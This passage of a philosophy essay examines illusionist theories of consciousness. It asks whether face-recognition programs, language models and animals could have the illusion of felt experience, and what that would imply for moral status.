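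But a robot could label an arm "mine" just because the arm moves when the robot sends it commands, and could then protect it from collisions. In Graziano's test, a speech engine connected to this model would report where the robot's arm was and that something was about to hit it, but would not report an inner experience. The robot could mistake another arm for its own, as a viewer can mistake one actress for another, without being wrong about the nature of its own states.

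Graziano describes the attention schema as an extension of the body schema, because attention takes hold of things somewhat as an arm does. If he is right, the body schema may be an evolutionary step towards the kind of model that leads people to claim to be aware. But an animal could have a body schema without that further model, so the rubber tail illusion is at best indirect evidence that a mouse has any illusion about its own experience.

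## The illusion of having felt experience

A mouse that reacts when someone grasps a rubber tail may be wrong about its body. Illusionists have proposed several accounts of what the illusion of phenomenality consists of, and so of what it would take for the mouse, or a phone, to be wrong about its own experience. On each account, the illusion requires something that a system could lack and still recognise a familiar face.

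### The postbox and the reddish feel

In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, Frankish (2016) compares felt experience to psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. If a performer seemed to have this power, scientists could revise physics to accommodate it, look for a known force that would explain it, or work out how a trick creates the appearance. Illusionists take the third approach to experience. They hold that introspection, our ability to notice our own mental states, creates the illusion by representing a complex physical state as one simple feel.

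Frankish calls whatever triggers such a representation a quasi-phenomenal property. For red, it is the physical property of the brain state that typically leads people to represent their experience as having a reddish feel. Nobody feels the property itself, and it may be a jumble of features with little in common except that they cause this representation. A weaker version of illusionism holds that felt qualities exist but that we are wrong to think of them as, for example, private or impossible to describe. Frankish doubts that this version is stable, because without features such as privacy, it is hard to say what a felt quality is except a property that makes us believe in one.

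In *Not Disillusioned*, a reply to his critics, Frankish (2016) says that he may be right to judge that he is seeing a red postbox but wrong to judge that the experience has a reddish feel. Similarly, "That's Jennifer Aniston" and "I'm seeing Jennifer Aniston" can both be true while "my experience of her has a certain private feel" is false. Only the last of these involves the illusion, and a viewer can name the actress without it. To have the illusion, a face recogniser would have to register its own perceptual states and represent them as having simple feels.

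One variant of illusionism doesn't fit this division. Many philosophers think that when we attend to our experience of a lemon, we find only the lemon, with its yellow apparently on the peel. Frankish therefore allows for an outward-looking illusionism, on which vision represents objects as having felt colours as well as physical ones. A viewer who makes no judgement about herself might then still see Aniston's hair as having a golden quality that nothing really has. Ordinary human face perception would be full of the illusion. Recognition still wouldn't depend on it, because we pick out Aniston partly by how her face and hair reflect light, which a camera can register without representing the golden quality.

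### Rich and sparse illusions

In *How rich is the illusion of consciousness*, Kammerer (2019) asks what kind of illusion the illusion of having felt experience would be. An illusion differs from an ordinary false belief because it resists new information. Someone who has only heard that two lines differ in length will change their mind when they learn otherwise. But the Müller-Lyer lines, which have fins at their ends, still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length.

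In a rich illusion, the mind represents something wrongly, through a process that new information can't alter. The Müller-Lyer illusion is rich, and so is a hologram of a cat, which still looks like a solid cat when you know it isn't one. In a sparse illusion, new information can't alter the representation either, but the representation is incomplete rather than wrong, and it inclines us to draw a false conclusion. Kammerer's example is an old stage trick in which a woman stands against a dark background with a black cloth over her head. The spectators see no head and conclude that she doesn't have one. Once they know how the trick works, they can stop drawing that conclusion, although they still can't see the head.

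The philosopher Daniel Dennett compares introspection to a computer desktop, where a simple icon stands for a complicated arrangement of data. Kammerer reads this as a sparse-illusion view, in which we wrongly assume that our states are as simple as the icons. He puts Graziano's attention schema in the same class, because the schema leaves things out. By contrast, Derk Pereboom has suggested that introspection may represent our states as having qualities they lack, which would make the illusion rich.

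Sparse illusions are easier to explain than illusions that attribute properties nothing has ever had. A brain saves effort by keeping its self-descriptions short, but it is less obvious why evolution would build machinery to attribute such properties. It is also unclear how a brain could come to represent them at all. We can imagine a golden mountain because we have come across gold and mountains, but on the illusionist's view nobody has ever come across a felt quality or anything it could be made of.

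Kammerer nevertheless thinks the illusion must be rich, because it is so hard to shake off. Almost every educated adult accepts that white light is a mixture of colours and that a desktop icon isn't what the file is really like. If the illusion of phenomenality were of the same kind, we should be able to accept just as easily that experience is physical. But in a survey of 3,226 people, most of them professional philosophers or graduate students, 27.1 per cent rejected physicalism about the mind or leaned towards rejecting it. Only 16 per cent found "zombies", beings physically identical to people but without conscious experience, inconceivable.

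Defenders of the sparse view can answer that experience differs from white light because anyone can use a prism to see white light split into colours, but nobody can examine a feel from another angle and see it split into its components. The survey is also indirect evidence, since philosophers may reject physicalism because of arguments they have read. The question remains open, but the answer affects what a system would need in order to have the illusion. On the rich view, it needs representations of its own states that already include a feel. On the sparse view, it needs incomplete representations of its own states and a tendency to infer that the states are as simple as they seem.

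This helps with the second commenter's puzzle about simplified models. The message "this is Jennifer Aniston" is incomplete in much the same way as an icon. It could lead to a sparse illusion if another system concluded that being Aniston's face is a simple property with no parts. People come close to this when they say that she just looks like herself. But the face region doesn't draw this conclusion, and recognising her doesn't require it. A person who did draw it would be wrong about a face, not about their own experience.

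### Three proposed mechanisms

Humphrey compares sensations to the Penrose triangle, a drawing of a solid triangle that couldn't exist in three dimensions. Richard Gregory built an ungainly object that looks like this triangle from one angle. As Frankish describes Humphrey's theory, the brain contains something similar, which Humphrey calls the ipsundrum. On a brain scan it would look like ordinary neural activity, but from the angle of introspection it seems to have impossible, otherworldly qualities.

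The mechanism starts with evaluative responses to stimulation, such as recoiling from something or welcoming it. These responses became internal during evolution, and they now interact with incoming sensory signals in complex feedback loops. When the brain monitors these loops, it represents them as felt. Humphrey thinks this "magic show" was useful because it gave animals a new interest in their own existence. Kammerer objects that natural selection could have achieved the same result by simply giving them a stronger desire to survive.

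Humphrey separates sensation from perception. Recognising Aniston is perception, because it concerns the outside world. Sensation concerns what is happening to the viewer, such as the glare of the screen. To have the illusion, a system would need the evaluative responses, the loops and something to monitor them, none of which helps to tell Aniston from Berry. A recurrent network that recognises faces has loops of a sort, but they needn't carry any evaluation, and the network needn't monitor them.

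Shabasson (2021), in *Illusionism about Phenomenal Consciousness*, explains the illusion as an unconscious inference. When someone looks at a ripe tomato, a process in the brain reads the resulting sensory state and classifies it, and the person becomes disposed to say that they are having a red feel. They can't introspect how the process works. They also take its result to be beyond error, and they assume, as Shabasson thinks everyone does about every judgement, that something justifies it. He reconstructs the inference roughly like this:

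I know infallibly that I am having a red feel.

If that is true, there is some property that justifies my judging it.

So that property, the redness of the feel, exists.

The person has no access to the neural property that the process read, so they believe in a different property, a felt redness. Because the inference is unconscious, they seem to be in direct contact with this redness. They also can't describe it, because, according to Shabasson, there is no detailed representation of it. Kammerer listed an early version of this theory among the sparse-illusion views, but Shabasson calls it rich, because he thinks the sense of infallibility comes from a part of the brain that new beliefs can't influence.

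On Shabasson's theory, judgements about faces don't produce the illusion because we don't treat them as infallible. A viewer who thinks she has spotted Aniston can look again and change her mind. But she can't look again to check whether the woman looked like Aniston to her a moment ago, because a second look shows only how the woman looks now. Shabasson suggests that we treat a judgement as infallible when we have neither the means nor the inclination to check it. This isn't enough, because a passport gate that takes only one photograph also has neither, yet it doesn't treat its match as infallible. It has no view about how reliable its matches are. To have the illusion, a system would have to judge its own states and also have some attitude to those judgements. Shabasson's theory requires the system to take every judgement to be justified, which may be too demanding for infants and animals,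 and he admits that this part of the theory is speculative.

Kammerer's own theory, in *The illusion of conscious experience*, links face recognition more closely to the illusion. He thinks we introspect by applying concepts that have two components. For example, the concept of an experience of red combines the ability to recognise red things with a general concept of experience, which comes from an inborn theory of how minds work. According to the inborn theory, a thing appears to us by causing an inner effect that resembles it. Kammerer holds that nothing in the brain fits this description, so the concept of experience applies to nothing.

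If he is right, a viewer who introspects an experience of Aniston's face uses her ability to recognise that face as one component of the concept. Recognition then helps produce this particular illusion, much as an ability to recognise oak trees helps produce a false belief that there is an oak in the garden. But the falsehood comes from the theory of experience, which recognising a face doesn't require.

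Kammerer introduced the theory to explain why illusionism seems absurd and not merely unlikely. You can easily imagine that your hands are a hallucination, even if you are sure they aren't, but it is much harder to imagine that you only seem to be having an experience. According to our inborn theory, a false appearance affects us just as a true one does. An illusion of having an experience would therefore have to affect us just as the real experience does. But according to the theory, being affected in that way is having the experience, so the experience would have to be both absent and present. This contradiction doesn't arise with Aniston's face, because we can be affected as if she were there when she isn't.

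### Lines, sockets and hidden circles

The Müller-Lyer illusion is rich, yet it needs none of these mechanisms. Suppose a system estimates where a line ends by averaging the true end with the tips of the fins, and gives the true end three times as much weight. Both lines run from 0 to 10. On one, the fins point outwards, with tips at −2 and 12. On the other, they point inwards, with tips at 2 and 8:

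Outward fins: ends at (3 × 0 − 2) / 4 = −0.5 and (3 × 10 + 12) / 4 = 10.5, so the length is 11

Inward fins: ends at (3 × 0 + 2) / 4 = 0.5 and (3 × 10 + 8) / 4 = 9.5, so the length is 9

The system will judge the lines unequal every time, even if another part of it stores the correct measurements. It has no representation of its own states, so its mistake is only about the lines. Human vision is more complicated, but the example shows that a way of measuring can be enough to produce a persistent mistake.

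People see faces in clouds, car fronts and electrical sockets, where two holes look like eyes and a third like a mouth. They still see the face when they know it isn't real. In 2020 Susan Wardle and colleagues found that the brain's response to such objects at first resembles its response to real faces, but becomes more like its response to ordinary objects within about a quarter of a second. In 2024 Mark Hamilton and colleagues tested a face-detection program on pictures of such objects. It missed most of the faces that people saw, but found more after further training on animal faces. The training made the program's mistakes more like people's, but that alone doesn't show that it gained felt experience.

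Illusions can also arise partly outside awareness. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle surrounded by small circles looks bigger than an identical one surrounded by large circles. In 2018 Lihong Chen and colleagues reported that the illusion persisted when they made the surrounding circles invisible to the participants. When they hid the central circle instead, participants became aware of it sooner if its surroundings made it look bigger. They found no such effects for the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer. Participants did eventually see the central circle, so the study doesn't show that someone aware of nothing can have an illusion. But the brain evidently did some of the processing that produces the illusion without the person being aware of what caused it.

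### A test for experience in machines

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks visual illusions can reveal whether a machine has experiences. In *Detecting Qualia in Natural and Artificial Agents* (2017), he proposes showing a machine an illusion it hasn't come across before and asking a multiple-choice question, such as how many black dots are in the picture. In his view, if the machine's answer matches what people report, it has probably experienced the illusion, though perhaps differently from a person. The tester can repeat this with new illusions to rule out lucky guesses.

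Repetition rules out luck, since a machine guessing among four possible answers would give the human answer to five illusions in a row about once in a thousand attempts. But a system could give the human answers without guessing or having experiences. For example, one that averaged line ends and fins would give the human answer to every Müller-Lyer figure. By the rule for updating on evidence, such a result only weakly supports experience, because a system without experiences could easily share the biases of human vision.

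Yampolskiy considers the objection that a machine might use a model of the human mind to predict what a person would see. He answers that if the model generates experiences, the whole system has them. But the dispute is about whether the model generates experiences at all. A weather program can predict rain without producing any, and a program that predicts human answers about dots may likewise have no experience of dots.

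Yampolskiy also cites neural networks that show the Müller-Lyer illusion although nobody designed them to, and others that confidently identify objects in what looks to people like random noise. He concludes that even today's simple AI systems are "rudimentary conscious". Later, in 2018, Eiji Watanabe and colleagues trained a network to predict the next frames of a video. When they gave it a still picture of coloured rings that seem to people to rotate, it predicted rotation. This supports Yampolskiy's prediction that machines modelled on the brain will show more and more human illusions without anyone programming them in. But we would also expect this if the illusions came from efficient ways of processing images that are useful to both brains and networks.

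Newer systems make the test harder to apply because they were trained on text about illusions. In 2024 Tomer Ullman tested programs that can discuss pictures, using images that resemble famous illusions but contain none, such as lines that really do differ in length. The programs often described them as illusions anyway. They seem to have recognised the type of picture and given the answer that usually goes with it. Yampolskiy insists on new illusions to prevent this, but a new picture may still be similar enough to old ones for a memorised answer to fit.

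For an illusionist, the test checks for the wrong illusion, because the one that matters is about one's own states. A machine could pass every question about dots and lines without representing its own states at all. It could also fail every question and still have the illusion of phenomenality, just as a person who saw every line at its true length could still take their experience of the lines to have a private feel.

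### A program that finds its colours hard to describe

A better candidate would make mistakes about itself. *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes a small program of this kind, written by Buck Shlegeris. The program "experiences" a colour when a user types in a command with a number between 0 and 255 and the program stores the number. A theorem prover, software that works out what follows from a set of statements, then answers questions about the colours. It can access the differences between the stored numbers, but not the numbers themselves.

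Suppose the program has stored 20, 24 and 90. It can say that the first colour is more like the second than the third, because the differences are 4 and 70. If the user asks whether the first colour is 20, the program answers that it doesn't know. It judges that each colour has some definite value but can't say what that value is. Now suppose another agent stores each colour as 255 minus the program's value. Its three colours are 235, 231 and 165, and the differences are again 4 and 70, so the two agents would agree about every comparison. When told that other agents also talk about colours and make the same comparisons, the program concludes that their colours could be inverted relative to its own, as philosophers have long imagined about people. It also judges that an agent can't be mistaken about its own experiences. Shlegeris adapted Kammerer's explanation for this judgment.

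These are some of the judgements that make human consciousness seem mysterious, and the program reaches them by reasoning instead of repeating stored sentences. But most of them are true. Its memory does contain a definite number, its reasoning system can't access that number, and another agent's numbers could be reversed. Only the judgement about infallibility is clearly false, since a fault could corrupt the memory. To have the illusion of phenomenality, the program would have to represent the hidden number as a private feel, but it represents the number only as a value it can't state.

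The program's judgement also leads only to an answer on a screen. Frankish suggests that the human illusion, by contrast, depends on a complex array of sensory states that set off many thoughts, motives and emotions. In remarks quoted in *Phenomenal Consciousness*, he says that we are disposed to think and say that our experiences have an indefinable character. The program's judgement is more than a bare output, because it follows from what the program represents about its colours, but it is much less than a conviction that shapes how someone thinks about their life.

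Muehlhauser doesn't think the program is close to being a moral patient, a being with moral status. He had hoped that programmers could keep adding features until it was hard to name anything about human consciousness that the program lacked. But even a few features took a lot of work, and the work clarified the theories less than he had expected. Some ideas were also hard to express in the program's simple logic, including the step from not perceiving that something has a property to perceiving that it lacks the property. The spectators make this mistake about the headless woman. A sparse illusion needs this inference, which the program lacks.

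One could give a face-recognition program the same additions. In the earlier matching example, the new photograph scored 0.96 against Aniston. Suppose a theorem prover received that score but not the lists of numbers behind it. It could conclude that the face is very like Aniston's and that it can't describe how. The program would then treat her look as indescribable, as people often do, but it would recognise her no better than before, because the match was complete before the theorem prover received the score.

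### "I see her clearly"

Suppose one program captions a photograph "Jennifer Aniston at a premiere", and another gives the same caption but adds "I see her clearly". The second program's extra words might reflect its own state, such as a precise representation of her face, or they might imitate what people often write about photographs. Researchers could test this by degrading the program's internal representation of the face without changing the photograph. If the program still said it saw her clearly, it would probably be imitating what people write.

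Researchers have begun to run tests like this on language models, which learn from human writing and so can talk fluently about experience whatever is going on inside them. In a 2025 paper, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own responses to hypothetical questions. A model predicted its own responses better than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour did, which suggests that the first had some information about itself that wasn't in that training data. But in another 2025 paper, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald found no such advantage when they asked models about grammar. A model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model.

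Later that year, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic intervened more directly. He found the pattern of activity that represents a concept in the model Claude, added it to Claude's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether Claude noticed an injected thought. The best-performing version noticed and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials, and very rarely reported an injected thought when he had added nothing. The text of the conversation gave no clue to the concept, so imitation can't easily explain the correct answers. The experiment that made Claude call a Spanish passage French is weaker evidence of self-representation, because the answer was about the passage, not about Claude.

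When a model correctly reports an injected concept, it represents one of its own states accurately, so the report isn't an illusion. An illusionist would want to know whether the model also represents that state as having a private feel, and evidence about this is much harder to interpret. In 2025 Cameron Berg and colleagues prompted several models to attend to their own processing, and the models often described subjective experience. When the researchers suppressed features associated with deception and role-play in one model, it made such claims more often. This counts against the simple idea that the model was just playing a part. But suppressing those features may have changed the model's answers in other ways, and the experiment had no independent measure of whether anything inside the model represented a feel. So far, researchers can check a model's reports about which concept is active,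 but not its reports about feelings.

A model that learned this way of talking from people may or may not have the illusion. Frankish suggests that our idea of a felt quality may combine a general concept, which we might have picked up from our culture, with an ability to recognise particular states of our own. Similarly, a believer at a séance might point at a wisp of muslin and say "that kind of ectoplasm". She learned about ectoplasm from other people, but she is still mistaken about the thing in front of her. A model could likewise learn the concept of a feel from human writing and then apply it to states it detects in itself. It would then have at least the beginnings of the illusion. If it only produced the words where people usually produce them, it would not be mistaking any state of its own for a feel.

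Our own reactions are a poor guide to which of these is happening. Frankish expects that we will find it natural to think of a humanlike robot as conscious while we talk to it, but will be strongly inclined to think it isn't when we consider how it works. The words "I see her clearly" encourage the first reaction, but they don't help the program recognise who is in the photograph.

### Whether an illusion has to be felt

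Many philosophers think that illusionism refutes itself. They say that an illusion of feeling must itself be felt, whereas a trick that seems to involve psychokinesis needn't involve any real psychokinesis. John Searle argues that there is no difference between how an experience seems and how it is, so if it seems to someone exactly as if they are having a conscious experience, they are having one.

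Frankish replies that the objection depends on what "seems" means. If seeming to have a greenish experience means having an experience with a greenish feel, then nobody can seem to have one without having it. But illusionists mean that introspection represents the person as having a greenish experience, and a representation can be false. The representation also needn't have a greenish feel, any more than the word "green" has to be printed in green ink. The illusion doesn't need a spectator inside the head either, since many unconscious systems can share the work of reacting to the representation. Frankish concedes that illusionists still have to explain how a brain could represent feels that don't exist. Until they do, the reply shows only that their view is consistent.

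The dispute affects which systems we can say have illusions. If having an illusion means feeling something, then any system that has one is phenomenally conscious. But a wrong estimate of a line's length does not then show that a system has an illusion. If having an illusion means misrepresenting something in a way that resists correction, the wrong estimate may show that the system has one, but not that it feels anything. Yampolskiy needs the second meaning to say that networks have illusions, but the first to conclude that they are conscious.

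Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, tries to show that the representation is what matters even in people. He imagines a chamber that can put you in agony while making you aware of it as intense pleasure, or the reverse. He bets that you would choose the setting that made you aware of pleasure, and would remember it afterwards as a delightful ten minutes. If so, the supposed agony makes no difference to what the time in the chamber is like for you.

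Many realists would say that the chamber is impossible, because we can't be wrong about our own pain. Shabasson answers that they then have to define an experience partly as a state that its owner knows to be an experience, which is circular. A realist could reply that some basic things have no non-circular definition. In *The Realist Dilemma*, Beghetto (2024) also argues that realists fail to establish a kind of infallible knowledge of experience that would rule out illusionism.

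If the illusionists are right, whether a face recogniser has the illusion depends on its structure, specifically on whether it contains anything that represents its own states as felt. Shabasson replaces experiences that we can't help knowing about with sensory states, which are physical and can occur with or without the person's awareness. A brain could use such a state to register that a face is Aniston's, whether or not it then represented that state as felt.

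## Whether the illusion must occur or need only be possible

A brain state that nothing represents as felt might still count as conscious if it would be represented as felt when introspected, just as sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. On this view, a phone's embedding of Jennifer Aniston's face might be conscious, but it isn't if the illusion has to occur.

Later in the forum exchange, the commenter who made the guess about faces distinguished three ways of turning illusionism into a moral test. They differ in how much of the work a process has to do for itself:

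On the loosest reading, a process is conscious in a morally relevant way if and only if someone could add suitable introspection and a suitable way of forming beliefs to it, and so produce a belief that something matters.

Middle reading: the same, except that one may attach only the way of forming beliefs, with no further introspection.

Strictest reading: the process produces the belief itself.

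Introspection here means anything that monitors or models the process. The commenter had earlier defended the middle reading but now tentatively preferred the strictest. They added that a belief about consciousness, such as the belief that one's experience has a reddish quality, might serve just as well as a belief that something matters.

### What Frankish, Graziano and Humphrey hold

The commenter attributed something like the loosest reading to Frankish, the middle or the strictest to Graziano, and the strictest to Humphrey. This is roughly right for Frankish, but his 2016 paper doesn't commit him to it. He leaves open whether the brain continually monitors its sensory states or whether they are "merely available to monitoring". Introspection typically misrepresents what he calls quasi-phenomenal properties as feels, so a state could have such a property when nobody is introspecting it.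 But he also says that our inner life consists in a kind of introspective self-awareness that creates the illusion. If a creature never represented its own experiences, they wouldn't be like anything for it, in the sense of "what it is like" that he accepts. That sounds closer to the strictest reading.

Introspection has a smaller role in his later remarks. According to PRISM's *Keith Frankish*, a summary of a podcast interview, he thinks many animals probably have conscious experience although they don't think of their states as private inner properties. To find out what it is like to be a bat, he would study what the bat can tell apart by echolocation, what catches its attention, and how this affects its feeding, flight and memory. In a remark quoted in *Phenomenal Consciousness*, he says that talk of what an experience is like tracks "the psychological impact worldly qualities make on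 us". On this view, that impact makes the bat conscious, so the bat needn't have the illusion, and it doesn't matter that someone could add introspection.

Graziano's imagined machines fit the middle reading if the speech engine stands for a system that forms beliefs, because he attaches it to an existing self-model. His claim that such a model makes its owner believe in its own consciousness fits the strictest reading. In both cases the belief is that one is conscious, and Graziano doesn't require a belief that something matters. The attribution is therefore correct only if beliefs about consciousness are enough.

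Humphrey's theory more clearly requires the illusion to occur. As Frankish describes it, the brain's feedback loops have no psychological effects until something monitors and represents them. Humphrey also thinks that natural selection favoured the illusion, and selection can't favour an illusion that never occurs, since it wouldn't change what the animal does. His theory is also the closest to the commenter's wording, because an animal with an interest in its own existence takes something to matter.

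### A recognition program and a face area

The matching program fails the strictest reading because it produces only a name. On the middle reading, someone could attach a system that forms beliefs from the program's scores. But the scores aren't about anything good or bad, so the attached system would have to supply the idea that something matters.

A program in training is a slightly better candidate, because training is meant to reduce the triplet loss, and an attached system might interpret a high loss as "this is bad". The commenter considered a similar case, in which a program learns from rewards by subtracting the average reward from the latest one, so a positive result means things went better than usual. The commenter doubted that such a number indicates any illusion of good or bad. In any case, the finished program recognises faces without calculating the loss.

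The program easily satisfies the loosest reading. An engineer could add a module that monitors the embedding and represents it as a private glow, and a second system disposed to believe that private glows matter. The program itself would then have contributed very little to the belief.

In a human brain, the face area is connected to systems for introspection and forming beliefs. A viewer can notice that she is seeing Aniston and believe that her experience matters, so the whole brain satisfies the strictest reading. The face area alone doesn't, because it only identifies the face. The verdict therefore depends on how much of the brain counts as part of the process, which none of the readings specifies.

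The first commenter thought it unlikely that the face area has illusions of its own that never reach awareness, because generating them would use some of the brain's resources and most would have little effect on behaviour. The second commenter answered that the brain's simplified summaries affect behaviour a great deal. But "this is Jennifer Aniston" isn't a claim that anything matters, so it isn't an example of the illusion in question.

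Covert recognition shows how much the choice of reading can matter. PH's brain registered something about whose face he was seeing, but he couldn't introspect it. Suppose that repairing the connection would have let him notice that he was looking at a friend, and that this would have mattered to him. On the loosest reading, the process was conscious in a morally relevant way even before the repair, but on the strictest it wasn't, because it produced no such belief.

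All three readings concern beliefs that something matters, and most acts of recognition involve no such belief. A father who spots his lost daughter in a crowd certainly has one, but it comes from wanting her back as well as from recognising her. Someone who sees Aniston's face on the side of a bus and thinks no more about it is still aware of the face by any ordinary standard. A process can therefore fail the strictest reading and still be conscious in some other sense. Dung (2022) makes a similar distinction in *Does illusionism imply skepticism of animal consciousness?*, suggesting that experiences that feel neither good nor bad may have no value in themselves, although they still help to explain what people remember and report.

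### Carruthers and thoughts that don't occur

Peter Carruthers developed a higher-order theory that also depends on what could happen. Rosenthal requires an actual thought about one's seeing, but around 2000 Carruthers required only that a perception enter a short-term store from which it can cause such thoughts. One of his reasons was that a glance at a crowd takes in a huge amount of detail, and the brain seems unlikely to form a separate thought about seeing each hat and scarf.

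His theory is much stricter than the loosest reading, because the creature must already have a system that can form thoughts about experience, and one that could be attached from outside doesn't count. A viewer has such a system, so her perception of Aniston's face can be conscious even while she is thinking about dinner. PH's information about a face isn't conscious because it can't reach that system, and a phone's isn't because the phone has no such system.

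Critics ask how a thought that never occurs can affect what an experience is like now. Carruthers answers that what a state represents depends partly on what other systems can do with it. On his view, because the viewer has a system that can distinguish how things are from how they seem, the viewer's visual state represents both Aniston's face and the seeming of Aniston's face. This answer relies on a disputed theory of representation. Without that theory, the availability of a thought would seem to add nothing to the experience.

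A theory that requires only a possibility can still count few animals as conscious. Dung notes that this approach led Carruthers to think that only humans and perhaps some other primates are conscious, since few animals seem able to think about experience at all. Frankish cites him as an example of the weaker version of illusionism, on which felt qualities do exist, so Carruthers was not an illusionist in Frankish's sense.

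### When the attached parts do all the work

The commenter worried that the two looser readings might be trivial. If one may attach anything at all, the attached parts can supply the whole belief, and almost any process will pass. Take the matching program's two outcomes, "match" and "no match", and three systems that someone could connect to them:

System A: "match" gives "this is wonderful", and "no match" gives "this is awful".

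System B: "match" gives "this is awful", and "no match" gives "this is wonderful".

System C: either outcome gives "this is awful".

If it is enough that someone could attach such a system, then a match is both wonderful and awful for the program. A doorbell would also qualify, since it too has two states. Requiring the belief to depend on the state rules out C but not A or B, and nothing in the program favours either.

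The commenter suggested that a system's own responses might determine which belief would be appropriate. When an animal pulls away from something and learns to avoid it, "this is awful" fits its behaviour better than "this is wonderful". The program just prints a name, without seeking out matches or avoiding them, so neither belief fits. This restriction gives a sensible result for face recognition, but it makes the imagined attachment look unnecessary. If the animal's avoidance determines which belief would be appropriate, we could just ask about the avoidance, as Frankish does with the bat.

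Another restriction is to count only introspection that really exists. Dung suggests that an animal needn't be able to introspect to have quasi-phenomenal states. It may be enough that it has the types of perceptual, emotional and motivational state that introspection misrepresents as felt in creatures that can introspect. This excludes A, B and C, since no actual creature introspects in those ways. Whether the phone qualifies depends on how finely one sorts states into types. It qualifies if the type is "state that carries the identity of a face", since its embedding is such a state, but not if the type includes the memories, emotions and motives that a familiar face stirs up in a person. Dung's suggestion doesn't settle which type to use, but Frankish's account favours the second, because he thinks the illusion depends on a whole array of such reactions.

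The strictest reading can also become trivial on some accounts of belief. The commenter noted that, on these accounts, a punishment signal, the activity of escape muscles, or perhaps even an electron's response to an electric field might count as a belief that something matters. They preferred to require that some other process represent the response, and suspected that nematodes have no such process. But they acknowledged that this requirement might not help much, because one could say that a worm's muscle represents the activity of the nerve that drives it.

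The earlier comparison with a petrol gauge suggests an answer, because what the gauge represents depends on how drivers use it. The muscle contracts in response to the nerve, which moves the worm, but nothing in the worm uses the contraction as information about the nerve. So the muscle doesn't represent the nerve's activity, let alone amount to a belief about it. The harder cases are those in which one part of a simple nervous system does use another's activity as information.

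### Which animals are conscious if illusionism is true

Dung argues that illusionism has no immediate implications for which animals are conscious, even though it denies phenomenal consciousness to dogs and people alike. He starts from one reason people ask which animals are conscious, which is to decide how much weight to give the welfare of different animals. If illusionism is true, facts about phenomenal consciousness can't help with that decision. According to Dung, the value that people attribute to phenomenal states then belongs to quasi-phenomenal states. We should therefore ask which animals have quasi-phenomenal states, and illusionism doesn't answer that question.

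The argument relies heavily on the claim about value, for which Dung offers several reasons. One, from Muehlhauser, is that someone with a hurt foot judges roughly that whatever this is, it is really bad, and the judgement applies to the state whatever its nature turns out to be. Dung adds that if illusionism is true, the usual examples of terrible pain are examples of quasi-phenomenal pain, so they show that quasi-phenomenal pain is bad. He also finds the alternatives unattractive. If only phenomenal states had value, illusionism would imply that nothing is good or bad. If they accounted for some of the value, it would imply that torture and factory farming are less bad than most people think.

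The example of the foot is ambiguous, however, because "this" could refer to the bodily and emotional disturbance that the person introspects, or to the disturbance together with the representation of it as an awful feel. Animals without introspection could have the first but not the second. The judgement about the foot therefore doesn't show whether the illusion has to occur. Dung thinks it probably doesn't have to, but says the relation between introspection and quasi-phenomenal states needs more study.

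Kammerer objects to a related proposal that phenomenal consciousness would have value if it existed, but that some other state always has the same value. He thinks this would require an amazing coincidence. Dung replies that it wouldn't be a coincidence if the other states necessarily accompany consciousness. An illusionist who accepts Dung's argument still has to study a sheep's emotions, motives and attention to find out whether the sheep is conscious in the relevant sense. The sheep's success with photographs of Barack Obama is only a small part of the evidence needed.

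### Whether simple systems count a little

The second commenter doubted that there is any line. They compared a simple punishment signal to an emoticon of a face, and a human mind to the Mona Lisa. There are many possible drawings between the two, and nothing qualitatively different appears at any point along the way. On this view, even a very basic representation that something is bad counts a little, and more elaborate representations of oneself count for more.

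A scale without sharp steps can still have a zero, just as a clean-shaven man has no beard even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs make one. The matching program represents nothing as good or bad and represents none of its own states, so a gradualist has no obvious reason to count it at all. The program that gives each number in its embedding a variance may represent the quality of its own states, so a gradualist who values self-representation might count it very slightly. But the standard program recognises faces without these variances, so recognition isn't the reason for the extra weight.

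Illusionism may encourage gradualism. Dung expects quasi-phenomenal properties to cover a mixture of perceptual, emotional, motivational and attentional features, and an animal may have some of these without the others. Some emotional reactions evolved very early, so almost any animal might be conscious to some degree. He describes two ways to resist this conclusion. Perhaps a single mechanism, such as global broadcasting, produces most of these features, and many animals lack it. Or perhaps we should reserve the word "consciousness" for the features that are important in ethics or science. By the second standard, the ability to tell faces apart would probably not qualify on its own.

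The commenter who made the guess about faces proposed a way to act on such degrees. Suppose that nematodes have beliefs to degree 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that nobody knows what cut-off c a system must reach to count. If every cut-off is equally likely, then:

P(nematodes count) = P(c ≤ 0.1) = 0.1

If 10^21 nematodes are alive and there is a 10 per cent chance that nematodes count, the expected number that count is 10^20. That is more than ten billion times the number of humans, so anyone who added up expected numbers and weighted each individual equally would have to put nematodes first. The commenter therefore preferred to divide effort among moral views rather than take expected values across them. On one simple version, nematodes might get a tenth of the effort. Both results assume that all cut-offs are equally likely. If every plausible cut-off were above 0.2, the chance that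 nematodes count would be zero.

### What the system cares about

The second commenter, who thought that even a worm cares about avoiding harm, suspected that people focus on the illusion because of a bias. Our verbal thoughts have access to the illusion but not to most of what happens in our nervous systems, so we may neglect the rest for the same reason that people neglect children dying of disease far away.

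Frankish's remarks support different answers. In 2016, he compared everyday talk about experience to a theatregoer's remark that King Lear's anguish was heart-breaking. There was no anguish on stage, but she isn't talking about the actor's gestures either. Similarly, he said, people's interest in their own experience is in the illusion itself, not the mechanisms behind it. In Open Philanthropy's notes of his discussion with Muehlhauser, *A conversation with Professor Keith Frankish* (2017), he says that a system has moral weight only if it has preferences about its own internal states. A chess computer may prefer to win, but that preference is about an external state of affairs.

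In the interview that PRISM summarises, his test is whether a system has interests. He would look for a creature that maintains itself, has goals that protect it, and reacts to good and bad outcomes in ways that guide its attention and learning over time. Whether it also talks about indescribable feelings doesn't affect whether it can be harmed. These conditions require more than the 2017 test, which a phone might pass too easily. A phone that slows down when it overheats is regulating an internal state, but the result matters more to its owner than to the phone, and recognising the owner's face doesn't give the phone interests of its own.

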